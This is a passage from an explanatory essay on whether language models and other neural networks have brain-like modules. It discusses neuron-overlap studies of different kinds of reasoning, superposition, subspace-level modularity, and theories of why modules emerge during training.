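In a model with 2 million neurons, the top 0.1 per cent for a task is 2,000 neurons. Two tasks of the same kind, with an overlap of 12.9 per cent, share about 457 of these, so most of their important neurons differ. Two tasks of different kinds, with an overlap of 3.0 per cent, share about 117, whereas two sets of 2,000 chosen at random from the whole model would share about two. Different kinds of reasoning therefore use mostly different neurons, but they share far more of them than chance would predict.

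The separation is also weaker when the sets are larger. With the top 5 per cent of neurons for each task, overlap was 14.1 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 10.2 per cent for different kinds. Some of this convergence is inevitable with larger sets. But in Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 5 per cent also lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on other kinds of task, compared with 43.0 on the same kind. Each ability seems to rely on a core of specialised neurons and a larger number of shared ones.

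Han and colleagues disrupted neurons by replacing each activation with its value from the other version of the same problem, which may make the separation look cleaner than it is. A neuron that helps the model process the sentence about the rubber duck may have nearly the same value for the sentence about the iron chain. Swapping the two values would then do almost nothing, even if the model couldn't process either sentence without that neuron.

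They partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two other methods, setting the neurons' activations to zero or to their average value. Both methods disturb a neuron even when its activation is the same in the two versions. Disturbing the language neurons still had little effect on other kinds of task, lowering scores by at most 0.7 points. This is good evidence that these particular neurons aren't essential for reasoning.

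However, the damage to tasks of the same kind was also much smaller. For physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 with zeros and 1.8 with averages. For social reasoning, it fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 with zeros and 1.9 with averages. Most of the original loss came from giving the model misleading information, and the model could often still do the tasks when the information was merely missing. Other neurons may be able to do the same work.

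### Reasoning or subject matter

Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect what a problem is about instead of the reasoning it requires.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks solely by how similar their prompts were in wording and meaning. The resulting groups matched the four kinds of task with index scores well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap. Simple word counts scored 0.12, and averages of standard word embeddings scored 0.36. SBERT, a network trained to match people's judgements of whether sentences mean similar things, scored 0.39. The vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to words before any processing scored 0.04.

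They also checked whether tasks of the same kind shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Such tasks did share more, whichever measure of prompt similarity was used, but the advantage was much smaller with SBERT (0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). SBERT is the measure designed to capture the meaning of whole sentences, so similar meaning may explain a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

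They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning ones. They found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division between kinds of reasoning. This shows that the problems alone don't produce the full pattern in every network. Subject matter could still contribute to the pattern in the larger models, which represent the meaning of a passage in much more detail. GPT-2 also tended to prefer the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which leaves little for attribution patching to detect.

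These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's importance just before the model answers, when some neurons may be helping produce a particular sort of word. All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, as do many of the coding tasks. Neurons that help produce numbers could therefore make formal tasks look alike even if the model solved them in quite different ways.

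Question format could also have influenced the grouping. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks show the model two solved examples before the real problem. If format did have an influence, those three social tasks might have been grouped with the physical ones. Moving only those three would still give an index of about 0.89, so a result of 0.78 doesn't rule out mistakes of this kind.

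A stricter test would use the same story for different kinds of reasoning. Suppose Ali drops Wei's favourite glass lamp on a stone floor. The model could be asked whether the object is broken and whether Wei is upset. Both answers should be "yes" in this version and "no" in one where Ali drops a cushion that Wei wants to throw away. If the model uses separate neurons for physical reasoning, disrupting them should affect the answer about the lamp more than the answer about Wei, although Wei's feelings also depend on what happened to the lamp.

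### What the tasks leave out

The choice of contrast also limits which neurons attribution patching can find. In one physical task, the model must choose whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and in the alternative version it must choose which is harder. Both versions require the same knowledge about bottles and bricks, so neurons that represent this knowledge could have the same activation in both and score zero, while neurons that respond to "easier" and "harder" score highly. Three of the four logic tasks have a similar problem, because their two versions differ only in whether the model must choose the right or the wrong conclusion.

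Most of the social tasks concern emotions, goals, relationships and moral judgements, and none is a false-belief story like Max's. The closest asks whether Ali believes or doubts that a candle is in the bakery after seeing it inside or outside. The physical tasks test verbal knowledge rather than quantitative simulation.

The comparison with the brain is inexact. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, and that they assigned tasks to brain networks according to what each network generally does. The task used to locate the physics network involves unstable block towers, whereas deciding whether pottery dissolves in water may draw more on general knowledge of materials.

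The study also covers only successful reasoning. Han and colleagues kept a task for a model only if the model got both versions right at least 60 per cent of the time, and then kept only the pairs it answered correctly. A model might use its neurons differently on problems that are difficult for it.

They examined only the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, could be shared more widely between kinds of reasoning. For example, the lookups that Prakash and colleagues found in a Llama model could help answer questions about both beliefs and objects, even if different feed-forward neurons contribute in each case.

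All six models had also gone through instruction tuning. Hanna and colleagues' results make it likely that the division between language and other abilities comes from next-token prediction, but they don't cover the divisions between formal, physical and social reasoning. Repeating the analysis on the versions from before instruction tuning would be a more direct test. Those versions might need solved examples to answer in the right format, as the models already do on the physical tasks.

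### What kind of module this is

Han and colleagues' study is evidence that language models share part of the mind's division of labour. The evidence is good for language and formal reasoning, fairly good for physical reasoning and tentative for social reasoning. The results best fit the neuroscientists' sense of a module, since damaging one set of neurons impairs one kind of task much more than others.

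The study provides less evidence about whether the models reason as people do, because it compared their answers with the correct ones and didn't test whether they make human mistakes. Attribution patching also identifies which neurons influence an answer, but not what those neurons represent. A neuron that makes the answer "sinks" more likely might respond to density, to weight or just to the word "iron".

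The mechanism could therefore still be a shortcut. A model could do well on examples like "hollow rubber duck" and "heavy iron chain" by associating "hollow" with floating and "heavy" with sinking, but it would then wrongly expect a heavy oak log to sink. Damage to the neurons behind such associations would look much like damage to a real physics module.

Fodor's definition also requires modules to be sealed off from the rest of the system's knowledge, and these aren't. Each layer of a transformer receives the combined output of all earlier layers, so neurons used for physical reasoning can in principle draw on anything that language or social neurons have contributed. Han and colleagues didn't test how much they do. But Fodor didn't think human reasoning was sealed off either, so the models wouldn't be less like people if these neurons shared information freely.

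## Modularity that single neurons do not show, and why it might arise

Han and colleagues judged how separate two kinds of reasoning are by counting the important neurons they share. This works well if each neuron has one function, but many have several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names in different contexts. Two kinds of reasoning could even share all their neurons and still be separate in a way that counting shared neurons would not detect.

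### More features than neurons

One reason neurons have several jobs is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on artificial data. To illustrate, a network with two neurons might have to record whether a story mentions a lamp, a lie or a lake. It can give each feature its own direction on a graph with one axis per neuron, with the directions 120 degrees apart. When the story mentions only a lie, the reading along the "lie" direction is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. Treating negative readings as zero then gives the right answer.

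If the story mentions both a lamp and a lie, each feature reads only 0.5. But if each feature appears independently in one story in a hundred, a story with a lie has about a 2 per cent chance of containing either of the other two features, so superposition works best for rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequently used features may need directions that overlap less with others. This might help explain why language neurons were the most selective in Han and colleagues' study, since a model needs grammar for nearly every sentence but seldom has to track a false belief.

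*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof that random starting weights can leave single neurons representing several features, even when the network has more neurons than features.

### Two functions on the same two neurons

A network that stores a physical quantity p and a belief b as a sum and a difference, as in the earlier examples, spreads both over the same two neurons. More precise damage can still impair one and spare the other. Suppose that p = 4 and b = 2, and that the neurons have the activations

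n₁ = (p − b)/√2 and n₂ = (p + b)/√2,

or about 1.41 and 4.24. This is the same as storing p and b on separate axes and then rotating the graph by 45 degrees. Later layers can recover both numbers, because p = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₂ − n₁)/√2.

If we silence the first neuron, p and b both come out as 3, and both are wrong. But we can erase just the direction that carries p by subtracting p/√2 from each neuron. The activations become −1.41 and 1.41, p comes out as 0, and b is still 2. The network has a part for physics and a part for beliefs, but these parts are subspaces instead of groups of neurons.

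Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such parts at three levels:

- **Neurons:** divide the neurons into groups, without mixing their activations.
- **Rotations:** rotate the activations before dividing them up.
- **Bounded linear maps:** also stretch and skew them, within a limit. This can separate two functions whose directions don't meet at right angles.

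Each level allows everything the previous one does. At every level, a training program looks for one set of coordinates that is enough for task A and another that is enough for task B, and leaves the rest over. The researchers then set one task's coordinates to zero, reverse the transformation and let the network continue running.

### Hidden divisions in small recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues score each result by subtracting the larger of the two unintended losses in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting a negative result as zero. In one experiment, small recurrent networks received noisy motion and colour signals, with a cue indicating which to report. They were right about 87 per cent of the time. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy by 36 points on motion and 4 on colour, while removing the colour subspace cut it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion.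 The score is about 0.28 from the unrounded losses (0.27 from the rounded ones). Guessing is right half the time, so the score could hardly have been higher than 0.37. Only the linear maps found this division, and the other two levels scored close to zero.

In their main experiment, they revisited the earlier finding that recurrent networks form distinct groups of neurons with some activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output) but not with others. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks of the same kind. Some used softplus, whose output is never negative and can grow without limit, and others used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. They then tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger.

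| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear maps | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Measured by neurons, the tanh networks had no modules, but their subspaces were clearly divided. The exact scores should be read with some caution. Linear maps include all rotations, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search did not find the best linear map. Saha and colleagues also reported the highest linear-map scores from all the settings they tried, so these scores are probably a little too high.

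The division disappeared when the tasks overlapped. One pair of tasks required the same comparison with and without a delay, and another required it with and without a cue about which signals to ignore. No linear map scored above 0.052 on either pair. Physical and social reasoning probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since both require a model to keep track of where people and objects are.

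### Syntax and semantics in language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for syntax and semantics in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, all trained only on next-token prediction. They represented each sentence by its average activations across tokens. They paired 3,900 sentences with paraphrases, and with sentences that had the same grammatical form but a different meaning. For example, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes might be paired with one about soldiers marching through mud. They then trained a map from the averaged activations to two subspaces, so that paraphrases were close together in one and grammatical matches were close together in the other.

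They then tested the map on 627 new sentences. To test semantics, they hid one paraphrase of a sentence among 70 grammatical matches and checked whether it was the sentence's nearest neighbour in each subspace. To test syntax, they hid one grammatical match among 70 paraphrases. With a linear map on GPT-2 XL, the paraphrase was the nearest neighbour in the syntactic subspace 21 per cent as often as in the semantic one. The grammatical match was the nearest neighbour in the semantic subspace only 5 per cent as often as in the syntactic one. When the researchers could only divide the neurons into two groups, the groups did equally well on each test.

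Saha and colleagues' abstract describes this as a dissociation under ablation, but they tested retrieval. They didn't remove either subspace from a language model and check whether its grammar or understanding got worse. Like a probing result, this shows that the activations contain the two kinds of information in separable form, but not that the model uses them separately.

It also isn't clear that people have a matching division. Saha and colleagues cite an fMRI study that found no reliable separation between syntax and word meaning within the human language network. They suggest that the brain might also separate the two in a way that single measurement points don't show.

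### Could the method create the separation?

A more flexible transformation finds separation more easily, and if it is flexible enough, it can find structure that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* with sentences like "Ana and Wei found a mango. Wei gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". They proposed an algorithm that records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and trained a transformation to find this record in a model's activations. Then they replaced the record with one from another sentence and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted.

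With a highly non-linear transformation, the answer changed correctly every time, even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear transformations, results were close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues tested the transformations on sentences they hadn't used to train them. Success on held-out data can therefore show that a transformation hasn't just memorised its examples, but not that the network, rather than the transformation, does the computation.

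Saha and colleagues used only linear maps and ran several controls in which their method should fail. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Shuffling the labels for a vision model also removed the apparent separation between an image's content and its artistic style. The method correctly failed to separate an exact image of a digit from the digit it showed, since anything that identifies the image also identifies the digit. Together with the failures on overlapping tasks, these controls are good evidence that the divisions in the recurrent networks are real.

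The language results are less secure. The training and test sentences came from different collections, but the shuffled-label controls didn't cover the language models, and none of the controls used an untrained network. An untrained language model's activations would still carry information about which words it had read, and Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words. The limit on stretching was also loose. In some vision experiments, the map stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others.

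If language models divide some of their work between subspaces, Han and colleagues' neuron counts understate the division. How much division a study finds may also depend on which units it examines. AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed success in finding units for reasoning among the numbers that each layer passes to the next. No activation function acts on those numbers one at a time, so there is little reason for separate mental functions to line up with individual numbers. Han and colleagues found a clearer division among feed-forward neurons, each of which has its own activation function.

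### Interference and energy

Han and colleagues suggest that modules arise because they prevent interference. Towards the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word can require making deductions, understanding motives and judging whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the network represented all of this in overlapping codes, each kind of information could corrupt the others. Learning can also cause interference, because a change to the weights that improves physical reasoning may damage something the network has learned about people.

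This is a good reason to expect separate subspaces, but a weaker one to expect separate neurons. In the rotation example, p and b share both neurons without interfering. They needn't interfere during learning either, because in a linear layer trained by ordinary gradient descent, an update based on one input doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to it. Interference alone therefore doesn't explain why Han and colleagues found a division between neurons.

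Modules might also form because they save energy. The brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons inactive during any one task reduces that use. Han and colleagues argue that modules can form without this pressure, because nothing in a language model's training penalises it for having more active neurons. This inference is reasonable, but they studied trained models and didn't vary either energy use or interference.

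### Experiments that vary the cause

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, varied the energy penalty in small networks. Each network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Separate neurons came to encode the two answers when activity and weights were penalised and activations could not be negative, but not without these constraints.

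Their theory also explains why modularity depends on the data. For example, two variables might each range from −1 to 1. A neuron whose activation can't be negative needs a constant added to keep it at or above zero, and the energy this takes is the square of the constant. Two separate neurons each need a constant of 1, so together they use 2 units of energy. A single neuron that adds the variables needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 at once. That takes 4 units, so separate neurons use less energy. But if the variables are never so low together that their sum falls below −1, the shared neuron needs a constant of only 1, which takes 1 unit, so mixing them uses less energy.

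Whether neurons separate therefore depends mostly on which combinations of values occur at all, rather than on how often they occur. Dorrell and colleagues found that removing the extreme combinations from the training data made neurons much more mixed than introducing an equally strong statistical dependence while keeping every combination. By this account, stories should favour separation, since almost any physical event can occur alongside almost any belief. But the theory assumes a penalty on energy use that language models don't obviously have.

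Noise can have a similar effect. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to calculate four unrelated functions of four inputs. Ordinary training and training with noise of a constant size both mixed the four calculations together, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four separate channels.

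They explain the difference by calculating the average error that the noise adds. Constant noise has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, Σw². Rotating the activations leaves this sum unchanged, so mixing does not increase the penalty. Noise that grows in proportion to activity acts like a penalty on Σw²h², where h is the activation of the neuron that a connection comes from. This penalty depends on how the network divides its work among neurons. Proportional noise produced clear modules with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks were less modular with tanh or sigmoid, which both flatten for large inputs. This fits Saha and colleagues' results with softplus and tanh.

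Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, also encouraged modules in Qian and colleagues' networks. A network can therefore face something like a penalty on energy use even if nobody meant to impose one. But the amount of data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

Penalties on the weights have given less consistent results. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five arithmetic rules with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer continued to serve several rules. These modules were sets of weights, not neurons.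 Qian and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on a simpler, linear network and got sparse connections but no modules.

All these experiments used small networks and problems that the researchers already knew how to divide. None compared language models trained with and without the proposed cause. The studies also set different standards for modularity. Dorrell and colleagues count a representation as fully modular only if each neuron encodes a single variable, whereas the different kinds of reasoning in Han and colleagues' models share far more neurons than chance would predict. An energy penalty might be necessary for a complete division in some networks but not for the partial one found in language models.

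### Models with specialised parts

Developers can also build separate modules into a network, but separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that parts of a network specialised only when extremely few connections linked them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. When modules instead competed for each input, some specialised in categories such as dogs or vehicles, though nobody had assigned those categories.

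Many large language models already have parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them to save computation. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AlKhamissi and others gave such experts brain-like specialities. The models reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, specialised whole models by making six versions of each of three language models, focused on sensory, spatial, numerical, social or abstract content, or on reasoning. They made one set with prompts and another with fine-tuning. They used each version's activations to predict fMRI activity in people reading or listening to text, then ranked the six versions from best to worst for each brain region. The version that matched a region would have an average rank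 of 3.5 by chance. With prompted Llama and one set of recordings, its average rank was about 1.9.

The matching versions did better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, significantly in 12, but the typical effect was small. Sourati and colleagues chose some settings by trying several, which can make a chance pattern look real. When they mismatched the versions and regions and repeated the selection, the average rank still beat chance by 0.31 places, compared with 0.55 for the correct matches. Other changes, such as prompting a model to be an expert in restoring typewriters or fine-tuning it on pirate English, didn't produce a comparable match.

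A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the prompted models must already have contained information relevant to each brain region. This doesn't show that the information was in separate parts, because a prompt about people could make social information more prominent throughout a model. Specialisation left the overall accuracy of the brain predictions largely unchanged.

The best evidence that built-in modules improve performance comes from Qian and colleagues' small networks. Those built with modules coped better with noise and could apply what they had learned to inputs far outside their training data. This advantage depends on the problem dividing in the same way as the network, and much of what a language model has to predict doesn't divide so neatly. The brain-like experts made their models easier to understand and control, but no better at reasoning.
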